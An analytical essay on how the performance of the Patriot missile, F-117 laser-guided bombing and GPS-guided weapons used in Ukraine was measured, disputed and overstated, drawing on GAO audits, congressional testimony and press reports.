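Much of the data that could have settled the question was never recorded. Patriots had no built-in recorders, and American commanders chose not to use the portable ones they had because they feared these might shut the system down. Without a recorder, a crew member had to press a button during an attack to print the tracking data for that moment. Hildreth found such printouts for only about 20% of the warhead kills the Army claimed.

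The Army's 1991 assessment relied mainly on two documents, and Davis found serious faults in both. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had filled in from telephone calls. In several cases, crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The official responsible for the spreadsheet said he had never intended it as an analysis.

The other document was a draft report on ground damage. One engineer had gathered its evidence in Saudi Arabia over a total of 24 days, and the report covered only about a third of the engagements there. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. One photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

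The report counted a warhead as destroyed by a Patriot unless someone found damage, although some units hadn't looked for any. Some Scuds failed to explode even though no Patriot had hit them. If a quarter of the warheads had been duds or had fallen unnoticed in the desert, this method would have given Patriots a 25% success rate even if they had never hit anything.

The people who assessed Patriot's performance also had an interest in the result. Nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices did the assessment with help from Raytheon. By April 1992, the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for analysis.

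At a House hearing that month, the Army called the Patriot's record "a miracle performance". It said it knew the system had succeeded but had no scientific proof, and that it had collected the best data it could in a war. Wartime conditions are a fair excuse for gaps in the data, but the Army had still calculated precise success rates from it. The Army did stop using the spreadsheet and gather more evidence, which led to the lower figures of April 1992.

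The Army had high confidence that a Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead in 11 engagements, 25% of the total. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992, NSIAD-92-340) found strong evidence for four of these, about 9% of all engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing a Scud slowing suddenly amid debris. In the other seven, the evidence showed at most that a Patriot had come close to the Scud and that nobody had reported damage.

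The 9% is not an estimate of how often the Patriot worked, because a Patriot could have destroyed a warhead without leaving proof. GAO concluded that nobody could say precisely how well the system had done. The House committee had doubts about even the four strongest cases.

The Army's assessment also left out how many Patriots it took to stop each Scud. Crews typically fired two at each target, and the deputy project manager told GAO that the number fired wasn't relevant to effectiveness. Crews fired 158 Patriots in all, or about six for each of the 26 successes the Army counted and about 40 for each of GAO's four strong cases.

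### The Israeli findings

Israeli investigators had better evidence. They inspected impact sites soon after each attack and, late in the war, attached recorders to a few Patriot units. Many of the Scuds came down around Tel Aviv, where people were likely to notice an explosion. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence journalist, told the House hearing that Israeli officers credited the Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two more. In 1993 Israel's wartime defence minister and its military chief of staff both said the Patriot had stopped at most one Scud over Israel.

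One success in about 16 engagements is 6%, while the Army's 40% implies about six successes. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success, because the Israelis reportedly counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. But Pedatzur also said that Patriot crews reported hitting Scuds that went on to explode on the ground. Israel had not officially released its studies by 1999, so outsiders knew of them only through interviews and testimony.

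Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the public dispute with an article published in the winter of 1991–92. He calculated from Israeli figures that damage in Israel was greater after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate.

### The news videos

Postol and his colleague George Lewis then studied television footage of the engagements. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) describes their method in full.

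Lewis and Postol first identified the warhead as the leading object in the stream of debris. News cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and at high altitude a Scud travelled about 67 metres between frames, so they used that distance as their unit of measurement. In the first frame that showed a Patriot exploding, they measured the gap between the warhead and the centre of the fireball. They counted a possible hit if the fireball covered the warhead, and a clear miss if the gap was at least three units.

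By September 1992 Postol had found 31 attempts to intercept Scuds that were visible on video, according to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992). He counted 24 clear misses and seven possible hits. He thought Patriots had hit Scuds in two or three of the seven cases, but saw no sign that any had destroyed a warhead. In two of those cases, the video showed an explosion on the ground afterwards.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified at the House hearing, objected that video would nearly always make a success look like a miss. The Scud keeps moving between the explosion and the next frame, so the Patriot appears to have exploded behind it. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, thought the lack of widespread destruction showed that something had stopped the Scuds, because each warhead held 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses.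 But duds and warheads that fell in empty places would also explain some of the lack of damage.

GAO consulted experts in universities, industry and government, who said the tapes couldn't support conclusions about hits or misses. The tapes had fewer frames per second than the 120 to 250 recorded at test ranges, a single camera can't measure distance, and broadcasters might have spliced together different engagements. The experts also pointed out that the fireballs looked more than 100 metres wide on the tapes, while a test photograph showed a burst of about 10 metres. GAO had now rejected the evidence on both sides, though its letter on the tapes relied on expert opinion, without a technical review by GAO.

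In 1993 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, appointed a panel to examine the dispute. Its members, Sullivan and colleagues, judged the objections to the video analysis "largely wanting". They agreed that the frame rate was too low to measure a near miss. But a gap of three jumps means the Patriot missed by at least two jumps, or about 130 metres, even if it exploded just after the previous frame. That is more than ten times the pellets' lethal range. No attempts fell between the possible hits and the three-jump limit, so the choice of limit did not affect the count.

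The panel had no firm explanation for the huge fireballs either, but an exaggerated fireball favors the Patriot in the count, because it is more likely to cover the warhead and be scored as a possible hit. A single camera can also be enough to show a miss, because a fireball that is off the Scud's path in the picture must have been off the path in reality.

Raytheon's Robert Stein and John Kantelis, together with Zimmerman, still disagreed. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), they argued that Lewis and Postol's criteria for success virtually guaranteed a finding of failure. That objection is somewhat persuasive for the possible hits, since poor footage can't show whether a few pellets disabled a warhead, but it doesn't explain the clear misses.

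The panel concluded that the Army's scores and the video scores absolutely contradicted each other. Lewis and Postol eventually scored at least 27 of the 44 engagements, including some with less complete footage. If Patriots stopped none of those Scuds, they stopped at most 17 of 44, or 39%, even if they destroyed every Scud in the other engagements, so the Army's 59% would be impossible. The panel didn't calculate a success rate itself, but said the Army should have used the videos.

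### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992, IMTEC-92-26) traced the failure to how the computer handled time.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next and looked only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second since the system started, then converted the count into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so each tick introduced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the total was

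3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud falling at 2,000 metres per second covers nearly 700 metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the error moved the range gate:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the computer would have reset the error to zero in 60 to 90 seconds.

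Two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, the Army received Israeli recordings showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. Engineers released corrected software on 16 February, but they didn't use the Israeli data to calculate when the system would fail. They assumed that nobody ran a Patriot that long, because its designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours at a time. On 21 February the programme office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

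A test that left the system running for a day could have exposed the problem, and the Army ran an endurance test after the war. The wartime success rates wouldn't have exposed it, because they counted only Scuds that crews had fired at and so left out the deadliest failure of the war, in which no Patriot was fired.

### What the public could not see

The Army classified its two main studies, most of the supporting data and its score for each engagement. So outsiders couldn't compare the Army's score for a particular Scud with video of the same Scud, which would have been the most direct test. Saudi officials also limited video coverage of the damage.

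GAO, Hildreth and the House committee's investigators saw classified material and published their criticisms. According to Sullivan and colleagues, nobody in the dispute, including the Army, ever said they needed a closed session to explain their findings. The missing recordings probably hindered the assessment more than classification did, because even people with full access couldn't replace them.

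### Later versions of the Patriot

People disagreed again over what to count in the 2003 Iraq war. The Army claimed a perfect intercept record, but *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reports that the Army's own study listed 23 Iraqi launches and nine intercepts. Both could be true if the Army counted only the missiles that Patriots engaged. Nine out of 23 isn't a fair success rate either, because some launches needed no response, including a missile that exploded soon after launch.

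The Army now buys the PAC-3 MSE, a newer missile that destroys its target by hitting it, so an explosion near the target no longer counts as a potential kill. In 2017 the Army intercepted all five targets in Patriot flight tests, according to DOT&E. With only five shots, the true rate could be as low as 55%. DOT&E issued a classified report on the wider operational test in April 2018.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) discusses the cost and supply of Patriots in light of the wars in Ukraine and Iran, but it gives no interception rates from either war. It reports that the Army has stopped using the Patriot's automatic mode because of friendly-fire incidents. It also repeats the Army's claim that a Patriot destroyed a Scud in January 1991.

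Patriot interceptors cost about $4 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PATRIOT Air and Missile Defense System for Ukraine*. A buyer would therefore need to know how many incoming missiles the system stopped and how many interceptors the crews fired.

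## Stealth aircraft and guided bombs in 1991

Laser-guided bombs became famous in the same war as the Patriot, when television showed them dropping down ventilation shafts. They were far more accurate than the bombs of earlier wars, but officials and manufacturers overstated their performance. The Pentagon reported that F-117 stealth aircraft had hit their targets with 80% of their bombs. In 1997 GAO used largely the same records to estimate that a planned F-117 strike had a 41% to 60% chance of hitting its target.

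### How laser guidance works

A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb with movable fins and a light sensor in its nose. Someone, usually in the aircraft that drops it, shines a laser on the aim point. The sensor detects the reflected light and the fins steer the bomb towards it. The bomb can therefore correct for wind as it falls, which no bombsight could do.

The crew needs a clear line of sight to the target and has to hold the laser beam steady on it until the bomb lands. A bomb dropped from 15,000 feet falls for about half a minute. If cloud or smoke blocks the beam during that time, the bomb loses its guidance, and if the beam slips onto the building next door, the bomb will follow it there.

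The F-117's angled surfaces and special coatings reflected very little of a radar's signal back to it. The Air Force kept the aircraft secret until November 1988, about five years after the first squadron was ready for combat. The F-117 carried at most two bombs and flew only at night in the Gulf War. The pilot, alone in the cockpit, found the target on an infrared display and aimed the laser, while a video recorder saved the picture. The Air Force argued that stealth also improved accuracy, because a pilot who didn't have to dodge missiles could keep the laser on the target.

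### What officials and manufacturers claimed

In May 1991, the Secretary of the Air Force said that hitting a target the size of an aircraft shelter took 9,000 bombs in the Second World War, 300 in Vietnam and now just one. In its final report to Congress in April 1992, the Pentagon said that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs and hit their targets with 1,634. Texas Instruments, which made the bombs' guidance units, advertised "one target, one bomb". Grumman said its A-6E bomber had found and destroyed targets "in any weather, day or night".

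The U.S. Air Force also claimed, in an April 1991 white paper, that F-117s were only 2.5% of the "shooters" in the region on the first day but hit over 31% of the targets. The 2.5% is misleading because, according to GAO, the "shooters" included fighters that couldn't bomb ground targets and more than 500 allied aircraft that never entered Iraq. Only 229 aircraft could both aim a laser and drop laser-guided bombs without help, and 36 of them, or 16%, were F-117s.

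### Why the two hit rates differ

GAO changed the Pentagon's calculation by discounting hits that the records didn't support and by counting planned strikes instead of bombs dropped.

After each night's missions, analysts at the F-117s' base watched the videos and recorded hits and misses in a database. GAO counted 1,677 hits in the database, slightly more than the Pentagon had reported, and found problems with 535 of them (32%). For 96 hits there was no video, and for another 69 the video was faulty or didn't show the bomb landing. For 49 hits, the analysts had added comments that contradicted the hit, such as "Dud wpn" or "Hit on wrong bunker". For 360 hits, the largest group, the database also listed how far the bomb had missed its aim point. Some hits had more than one of these problems.

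In peacetime training, the same unit had scored any bomb without video as a miss and called an error of more than 3 feet "gross". During the war, it counted a bomb as a hit if it had probably harmed the enemy, even if it missed its bunker and struck a different one. The looser rule is defensible up to a point, since a 2,000-pound bomb that lands 4 feet from a radar will wreck it. But the Air Force described a stricter rule to the public, saying in a later white paper that a bomb that hit the right building but not the chosen spot had counted as a miss.

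Removing all 535 doubtful hits lowers the rate from 80% to about 55%. GAO presented this as the worst case, and the true rate was probably higher. Distance from the aim point was recorded for 360 of the doubtful hits, and half of those landed within about 5 metres. Counting only that half as hits would bring the rate back above 60%. Other doubtful hits clearly should not have counted, including one bomb that landed 540 feet (about 165 metres) away.

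The second change was to the denominator. The Air Force planned 2,271 F-117 strikes, each of which meant sending one aircraft to drop one or more bombs on a particular aim point. In 569 of these strikes (25%), the aircraft dropped nothing, usually because of the weather. The Pentagon's 80% leaves these strikes out. GAO included them by multiplying the hit rate by the 75% chance that the aircraft would drop its bombs at all:

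| What the rate covers | All reported hits accepted | Doubtful hits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped | 80% | 55% |
| Planned strikes | 0.75 × 80% = 60% | 0.75 × 55% = 41% |

The 80% and the 60% therefore describe the same hits. An engineer assessing the guidance needs the share of dropped bombs that hit, while a commander deciding how many aircraft to send needs the share of planned strikes that hit. GAO's figure for planned strikes slightly understates the chance of at least one hit, because some strikes used two bombs.

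GAO wrongly called the 41% to 60% range a "bomb hit rate" in its own cover letter. The Pentagon made a similar mistake in its reply. It accepted that the new figure corrected "exaggerated information" in its report to Congress, but said that two out of every five bombs delivered had been on target. That was too low, since at least 55% of the bombs that F-117s actually dropped were hits.

### How many bombs each target took

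GAO checked the "one target, one bomb" claim against 20 targets, mostly bunkers, aircraft shelters and bridges, that each had a single aim point. Crews had attacked all of them with the newest type of laser-guided bomb. They dropped at least two bombs on every target, four on average and ten at most.

The Pentagon pointed out, and GAO agreed, that hardened shelters and bridges often need more than one bomb even after a direct hit, so three bombs out of four did not necessarily miss. The advertisement was still wrong, because a buyer who planned on one bomb for each bunker would run out of bombs.

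Poor damage assessment also used up bombs. At Tallil airfield, at least seven laser-guided bombs hit one bunker, although video showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage. The Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that crews had flown two unnecessary attacks because nobody had passed on or understood the information in time. Across the campaign, the agency assessed damage to only 357 of 862 strategic targets. Commanders who didn't know whether a target was out of action often sent aircraft back to be sure.

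Destroyed targets received an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones. These figures are weaker evidence about accuracy than the sample of 20, because a single "target" in the database could be an entire airfield with dozens of aim points. They do show how heavily the campaign relied on unguided bombs. Guided weapons made up 8% of those used but 84% of the cost. A laser-guided bomb cost over $30,000 on average, compared with $649 for an unguided one.

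The Air Force often cited an attack on the nuclear research centre outside Baghdad as proof of the new weapons' efficiency. A raid by 56 F-16s with unguided bombs had failed, and General Buster Glosson told Congress that a small group of F-117s destroyed three of the centre's four reactors a few nights later. GAO found that F-117s returned on seven more nights and dropped another 66 bombs. Near the end of the war, intelligence analysts still recommended hitting four more aim points if the goal was to shut the site down completely.

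### Cloud, smoke and altitude

Cloud and smoke blocked lasers and infrared cameras over Iraq, just as they had hidden targets from bombardiers over Germany. Dust, haze and even high humidity could also interfere with the sensors. The weather was the region's worst in 14 years. Cloud covered at least a quarter of the sky on 31 of the war's 43 days, and more than half of it on 21 days. Weather stopped 412 of the planned F-117 strikes, or 18%.

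Grumman's "any weather" claim was true only for unguided weapons. The A-6E's radar worked through cloud, so the crew could still drop those, but the guided weapons dropped in this war generally needed clear air.

After early losses to guns and shoulder-fired missiles, commanders kept most aircraft above 12,000 to 15,000 feet. This protected crews but put more cloud and haze between them and their targets. From that height, pilots sometimes couldn't tell a tank from a truck, or whether another aircraft had already destroyed a target.

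Conditions could easily have been worse. Baghdad has historically had cloud at or below 3,000 feet only 9% of the time, compared with 33% at Osan in South Korea and 64% in St Petersburg. Iraq also used few countermeasures such as jamming, and its air force mostly hid or fled.

### Hitting the right thing

Even a perfect hit rate would not show whether planners had chosen the right aim points or whether hitting them achieved anything. The videos made it easy to assume that a bomb that hit its aim point had been aimed at the right place and had achieved its purpose.

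Iraq's nuclear programme shows the difference most clearly. By the end of the war, analysts judged that bombing had succeeded against 16 of the 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical sites, or 76%. United Nations inspectors later found so many more nuclear facilities that the ones hit during the war made up less than 15% of the total. GAO concluded that the nuclear programme had survived virtually intact. Better guidance could not have helped aircraft hit sites that planners didn't know about.

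Choosing the wrong target can also make an accurate bomb more deadly. On 13 February 1991, F-117s bombed a bunker in Baghdad's Amiriyah district that planners believed was a military command post. The bombs hit their target and killed hundreds of civilians sheltering inside.

Sometimes pilots hit a suitable target without getting the result planners wanted. Lockheed, the F-117's manufacturer, claimed that the aircraft struck 37 important targets on the first night and "collapsed" Iraq's air defences. The records show reported hits on 21 of the 37. Fifteen of the targets belonged to the air defence system, and the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed the damage to 11 of these. Two needed no further attack, eight were still working, and the result for the last was unclear. Another 167 aircraft attacked air defence targets that night, so not all the damage can be credited to the F-117s. On the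 fifth day, Air Force intelligence described the system as "down but not out".

The attacks on electricity and oil did much more physical damage. They shut down the national power grid. Planners had hoped the blackouts would weaken support for Saddam Hussein, but investigators found no sign that they did. The CIA estimated that bombing also shut down more than 90% of Iraq's oil refining. This made little difference to the ground war, which lasted 100 hours, because the Iraqi army already had enough fuel for weeks or months.

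### The case for a more favourable view

The Pentagon partly agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations, which were to improve sensors and damage assessment and to reconsider how many guided weapons to buy. But Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, called the analysis simplistic. According to The Spokesman-Review, he argued that the newer weapons had faced the toughest defences, so comparing them with older ones was unfair.

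GAO's audit found that F-117s took part in 1.4 successful attacks on targets for every unsuccessful one, about the same as the much cheaper F-16 at 1.5. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, complained that the audit left the impression that stealth and guided bombs were no better than older systems. This is a good objection to the comparison of ratios. Planners gave the F-117s many of the buried and reinforced targets, so similar ratios don't show that the aircraft were equally good.

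Another comparison also makes the F-117 look worse than it should. On 49 targets that both types attacked, F-111F bombers reported hits in 85% of strikes and F-117s in 80%. But the F-111Fs dropped about two bombs per strike, and a strike counted as a hit if either bomb hit. If each bomb had only a 60% chance of hitting, at least one of two would hit in 84% of strikes (1 − 0.4²). The F-117s averaged 1.1 bombs per strike, so they may well have been more accurate per bomb.

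The F-117's survival record was also better than the audit implied. Iraqi defences never hit one, although F-117s dropped bombs in 1,702 strikes. At the rate GAO cited, 1.7 aircraft lost or damaged per 1,000 strikes, about three F-117s would have been lost or damaged, and the chance of none would have been 6%. GAO had argued that none was the most likely result for any aircraft that flew as many missions. A better reason for caution is that F-117s flew only at night, when the F-16s and F-111Fs had no losses either.

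None of these objections affects the recalculated hit rate, which used only the F-117's own records.

The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) took a more favourable view of the campaign. The Air Force paid for the study but gave its director, the political scientist Eliot Cohen, considerable independence. The survey accepted the 80% hit rate and argued that the war had fundamentally changed the balance between air and ground forces. It was more careful about results, and said that even the number of tanks destroyed was open to dispute. Cohen, as quoted by the Project on Defense Alternatives, thought it was "probably too soon" to announce a new era of warfare.

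The two studies conflict less than their reputations suggest. GAO also called the war perhaps the most successful the United States had fought in the 20th century. The survey mainly covered what the whole air campaign achieved, while the auditors checked specific claims about weapons. The campaign could have succeeded even if the 80% figure was too high.

### Six years to a public audit

The Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War’s Workhorse Weapons Lose Accuracy Points in Analysis* used leaked classified data to report in April 1992 that F-117s had hit their primary targets in about 60% of missions. Senior officers had claimed 90%. The article also reported that precision weapons had needed two shots for each small target, not one. More than a year after the war, the Pentagon still refused to show the public a video of a miss.

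GAO finished its full audit in July 1996, but the Pentagon had classified much of the data. The public got only a summary with conclusions and recommendations and couldn't check the calculations behind them. At the request of Representative John Dingell, the Pentagon reviewed the secret version and cleared about 85% of the classified material. GAO released the declassified version on 30 June 1997, more than six years after the war ended.

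Even then, the Pentagon withheld the hit rate of the Tomahawk cruise missiles that the Navy had fired at Iraq. The Pentagon had told Congress that the missile's "launching system" succeeded 98% of the time, but that figure didn't measure how many missiles hit their targets. The Los Angeles Times had reported in 1992 that slightly more than half did.

The delay mattered because the Pentagon was already basing decisions on the war. Its 1993 review of American forces cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs as a reason to buy advanced weapons. By mid-1996 the services had bought or were buying more than 300,000 guided weapons for over $58 billion. Some of the new ones would steer by satellite signals, which pass through cloud, but GAO noted that some experts already worried that the signals could be jammed.

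## Satellite-guided shells and bombs in Ukraine

The experts who worried about jamming were right. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the United States gave Ukraine several weapons guided by the Global Positioning System (GPS). One of them, the Excalibur artillery shell, reportedly hit its target 70% of the time at first. By August 2023, Russian forces had learned to disrupt its guidance, and the rate had fallen to 6%. Unlike the Sparrow, which disappointed from its first fights over Vietnam, Excalibur worked well in combat for months before it failed.

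### How a satellite-guided weapon steers

GPS satellites continuously broadcast the time and their positions. A receiver in the weapon uses the signals from at least four satellites to calculate where the weapon is. The crew loads the target's coordinates beforehand, and during the flight a computer compares them with the weapon's position and moves the fins to correct the course. Unlike a laser-guided bomb, the weapon works through cloud and smoke. But if an observer reports the wrong coordinates, the weapon will miss the target even when its guidance works correctly.

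Excalibur is a satellite-guided 155-millimetre shell that glides to its target on fins. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that adds similar guidance to an ordinary bomb.

GPS signals are easy to drown out because they travel 20,200 km and arrive very weak. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, puts their strength at about −127 on the decibel scale that engineers use, where every 10 units means a tenfold change in power. The signal from a 10-kilowatt Russian jammer, the Zhitel, still measures about −55 at a distance of 30 km. With no hills in between, the jamming is

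10^((127 − 55)/10) ≈ 16 million

times as strong as the GPS signal.

An enemy can also imitate the satellites' signals, which is called spoofing. The receiver then calculates the wrong position, and the weapon steers towards the wrong place. According to Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says* (2024), anyone can now build a spoofer cheaply from a programmable radio and free software.

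Military receivers can reject signals that lack a secret code. This stops simple spoofing, but it doesn't help when a jammer drowns out the coded signal. An enemy may also capture the genuine signal and rebroadcast it more strongly, with small changes. Some antennas can block signals from the jammer's direction, but blocking several jammers in different places may leave too few satellites in view.

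Most of these weapons also have inertial guidance as a backup. Sensors measure acceleration and turns, and the computer adds them up to estimate how far the weapon has moved. Jamming can't affect this directly, because it uses no radio signals, but small errors build up during flight. A JDAM lands within about 5 metres of its target with GPS and within about 30 metres without it. If both figures are CEPs, meaning half the bombs land within that distance, losing GPS cuts the share that land within 5 metres from 50% to about 2%. A bomb that lands 30 metres off may still destroy a fuel depot, but it will probably miss a bunker. The backup also gives little protection if the computer accepts a false GPS position.

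### Excalibur before Ukraine

The Army ran Excalibur's operational test at Yuma, Arizona, in early 2014. Half the shells landed within 2 metres of the aim point, compared with a requirement of 10 metres, and 97% worked properly. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* also reports that the shell was accurate enough "irrespective of the presence or absence of GPS jamming".

Excalibur also had a good combat record. American forces first used it in Iraq in 2007, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US quietly provides Ukraine with most accurate artillery shell*. DOT&E found from Army reports that units in Iraq and Afghanistan had used earlier versions effectively in towns. But the enemies in those wars could not jam GPS as Russia can.

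The testers at Yuma had therefore considered the countermeasure that later defeated the shell. DOT&E's public summary doesn't describe the jammers, so outsiders can't tell how they compared with Russian ones. Even with powerful jammers, a two-month test measures accuracy against the equipment the Army chose. Russian operators had many months to see where shells fell and adjust their methods.

### Where the 70% and the 6% came from

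The drop from 70% to 6% became well known through *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024), written testimony to a House subcommittee. Patt, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, wrote that the drop took six weeks. In a footnote, he credited Jack Watling, a land warfare researcher at RUSI who had interviewed Ukrainian commanders. But in spoken testimony, Patt said the drop took "a few months".

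Watling later published the figures with different timing in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025), which gives 70% for the first shells used in Ukraine and 6% for August 2023, about a year later. Most of the early misses happened because the people calling for fire gave wrong coordinates. The paper draws on observations in Ukraine and elsewhere and on interviews with engineers and military operators.

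The most detailed numbers come from confidential Ukrainian studies that journalists obtained in 2024. The Washington Post reported on them first, and the New York Times' *Some U.S. Weapons Stymied by Russian Jamming in Ukraine* then drew on two studies, although its reporter saw only one. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* summarises the findings. Researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells that Ukrainian crews fired on three parts of the front between December 2022 and August 2023. Confirmed hits fell from 55% in January to 7% in July and 6% in August.

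| Who gave the figures | Early hit rate | Later hit rate | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, in writing | 70% | 6% | Six weeks |
| Patt, in speech | 70% | 6% | "A few months" |
| Watling and Sylvia | 70% at first use | 6% in August 2023 | About a year |
| The Washington Post | Over 50% in early 2023 | Under 10% | Several months |
| The New York Times | 55% in January 2023 | 6% in August 2023 | Seven months |

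Both starting figures may be right, since the 70% is for the first shells in 2022 and the 55% is for January 2023. The 6% for August appears in both accounts, so it may come from a single set of data rather than two independent measurements.

The whole decline took longer than six weeks, but the rate could have fallen that fast in one area when new jammers arrived. *Electronic warfare* (2023), an article in The Economist, dates the change to March 2023, after which weeks passed without a hit.

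The 6% figure is also less precise than it looks. The Ukrainian researchers counted hits that someone had seen, and observing hits is usually difficult near the front. They warned that crews had fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many had landed unobserved. If crews fired only 100 shells in August, six hits would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. If the researchers counted unobserved shells as misses, the true rate was higher. Neither problem is likely to explain a fall from 55%.

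Jamming may not be the only cause. Other Western countries supplied guided shells, not all of which used GPS, and the Post reports that these also became less effective, for unclear reasons.

The people who released the figures also had their own purposes. Ukrainian officials discussed the studies to draw attention to their army's needs, and Patt was arguing for faster software updates. A senior American official told the Post that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes supplied fixes within hours or days, but gave no examples.

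Keeping the studies confidential made sense because monthly hit rates for each part of the front would have helped Russia learn which jammers worked best. But Russian troops could already see that shells were missing their targets. By the time the public learned the numbers, Ukraine had stopped using Excalibur and the United States had stopped sending it.

Excalibur's hit rate therefore means little without a date and an opponent. The 2-metre accuracy at Yuma, the good results in Afghanistan and the 6% hit rate in Ukraine can all be correct, but only the Ukrainian figure would have helped a commander facing Russian jammers in August 2023.

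### What a lower hit rate costs

In November 2022 the US Army ordered more than 1,000 Excalibur shells for $84 million, according to its *$84 million contract awarded for Excalibur replenishment*. That is at most about $84,000 a shell. Dividing the price by the hit rate gives the average cost of a hit. The last column shows how many shells a crew would need for a 90% chance of at least one hit.

| Hit rate | Cost per hit | Shells for a 90% chance |
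|---|---|---|
| 70% | $120,000 | 2 |
| 55% | $153,000 | 3 |
| 10% | $840,000 | 22 |
| 6% | $1.4 million | 38 |

The figures in the last column are too optimistic when hit rates are low, because a jammer beside the target affects every shell. A crew that has missed ten times will probably keep missing until someone destroys the jammer.

The Ukrainian study put the cost per hit higher, at $300,000 early on and $1.9 million in August 2023. The August figure is consistent with a price of $100,000 a shell and one hit in 19 shots, the worst rate a source described to the Times. At that price, $300,000 a hit would mean one hit in three shots, which doesn't match the study's 55% hit rate. The researchers may have included other costs or used a different period.

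### The bomb that Ukraine threw aside

The Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB) combines an existing glide bomb, the GBU-39, with a rocket motor so crews can fire it from the ground. It has a range of about 94 miles. Saab, which developed it with Boeing, claimed it was accurate to within three feet and could withstand jamming, according to The War Zone's *Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb Headed To Ukraine*.

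In April 2024 William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that a ground-launched version of an air-dropped weapon, which the United States had rushed to Ukraine, "didn't work". The War Zone's *Have Ground Launched Small Diameter Bombs Been ‘Thrown Aside’ By Ukraine?* quotes his remarks. LaPlante didn't name the weapon, but the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB) is the only known weapon that fits his whole description. He said officials had decided to test it only for safety and leave the rest of the testing to combat, which he called operational testing "non-cooperative with the Russians". Soldiers fighting for their lives, he said, will try such a weapon three times and then throw it aside.

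Skipping the usual tests was understandable, because Ukraine needed the weapon quickly and an American test range couldn't fully reproduce Russian jamming. But LaPlante also blamed the ground launch, tactics and training, and testers could have found some of those problems on a range.

The air-dropped GBU-39 also combines GPS and inertial guidance, yet the Ukrainian assessments found that nearly 90% of those dropped hit their targets. The assessments attributed this to the bomb's small size, which makes it harder to detect and intercept, but that doesn't explain why jamming affected it less. The War Zone suggests that the ground-launched version suffers more because it flies almost twice as far, which leaves more time for inertial errors to grow.

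In March 2025, *US resumes supply of modernised high-precision guided GLSDB bombs to Ukraine* (Diakonov, 2025) reported that an upgraded GLSDB would soon return to the battlefield. Engineers had made it more resistant to jamming and strengthened its internal connections, which suggests that the rocket launch had been damaging some of the bombs. They fired 19 to test the changes. Even if all 19 had worked, the tests would have given 95% confidence only that the weapon worked at least 85% of the time under test-range conditions.

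### How some weapons recovered

JDAM bombs lost accuracy faster than Excalibur shells but recovered better. They surprised Russian forces when Ukraine began using them in February 2023, but within weeks some were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 km. The largest misses far exceed the 30 metres expected from inertial guidance. Spoofing could explain them, or the inertial system may have started from a poor estimate of its position because the Soviet-built aircraft that dropped the bombs couldn't send them navigation data.

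The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance in May 2023. Russia then increased its jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, though it stayed above 60% for much of the year. The update kept the bomb useful but didn't permanently solve the jamming problem.

Ukrainian officials disagree about how well the guided rockets fired from HIMARS launchers work. One told the Post that they had become "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war. The military command still considered them effective, although jamming could make them miss by 50 feet or more. Both views may come from real experience, since a rocket that misses by 50 feet might still damage an ammunition depot, but one aimed at a pontoon bridge would land in the water. In January 2024 the command asked for older, unguided cluster rockets, which jamming can't affect and which scatter explosives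 over a wide area.

Jammers are also vulnerable to attack because a powerful jamming signal reveals the jammer's location. Ukrainian forces have had some success destroying jammers with drones before firing their rockets. But by 2024 Russia had truck-mounted systems every six to nine miles along the front, according to an analyst quoted by Defense One, so destroying one might open only a small gap for a short time. Jamming can also disrupt Russia's own radios and satellite navigation.

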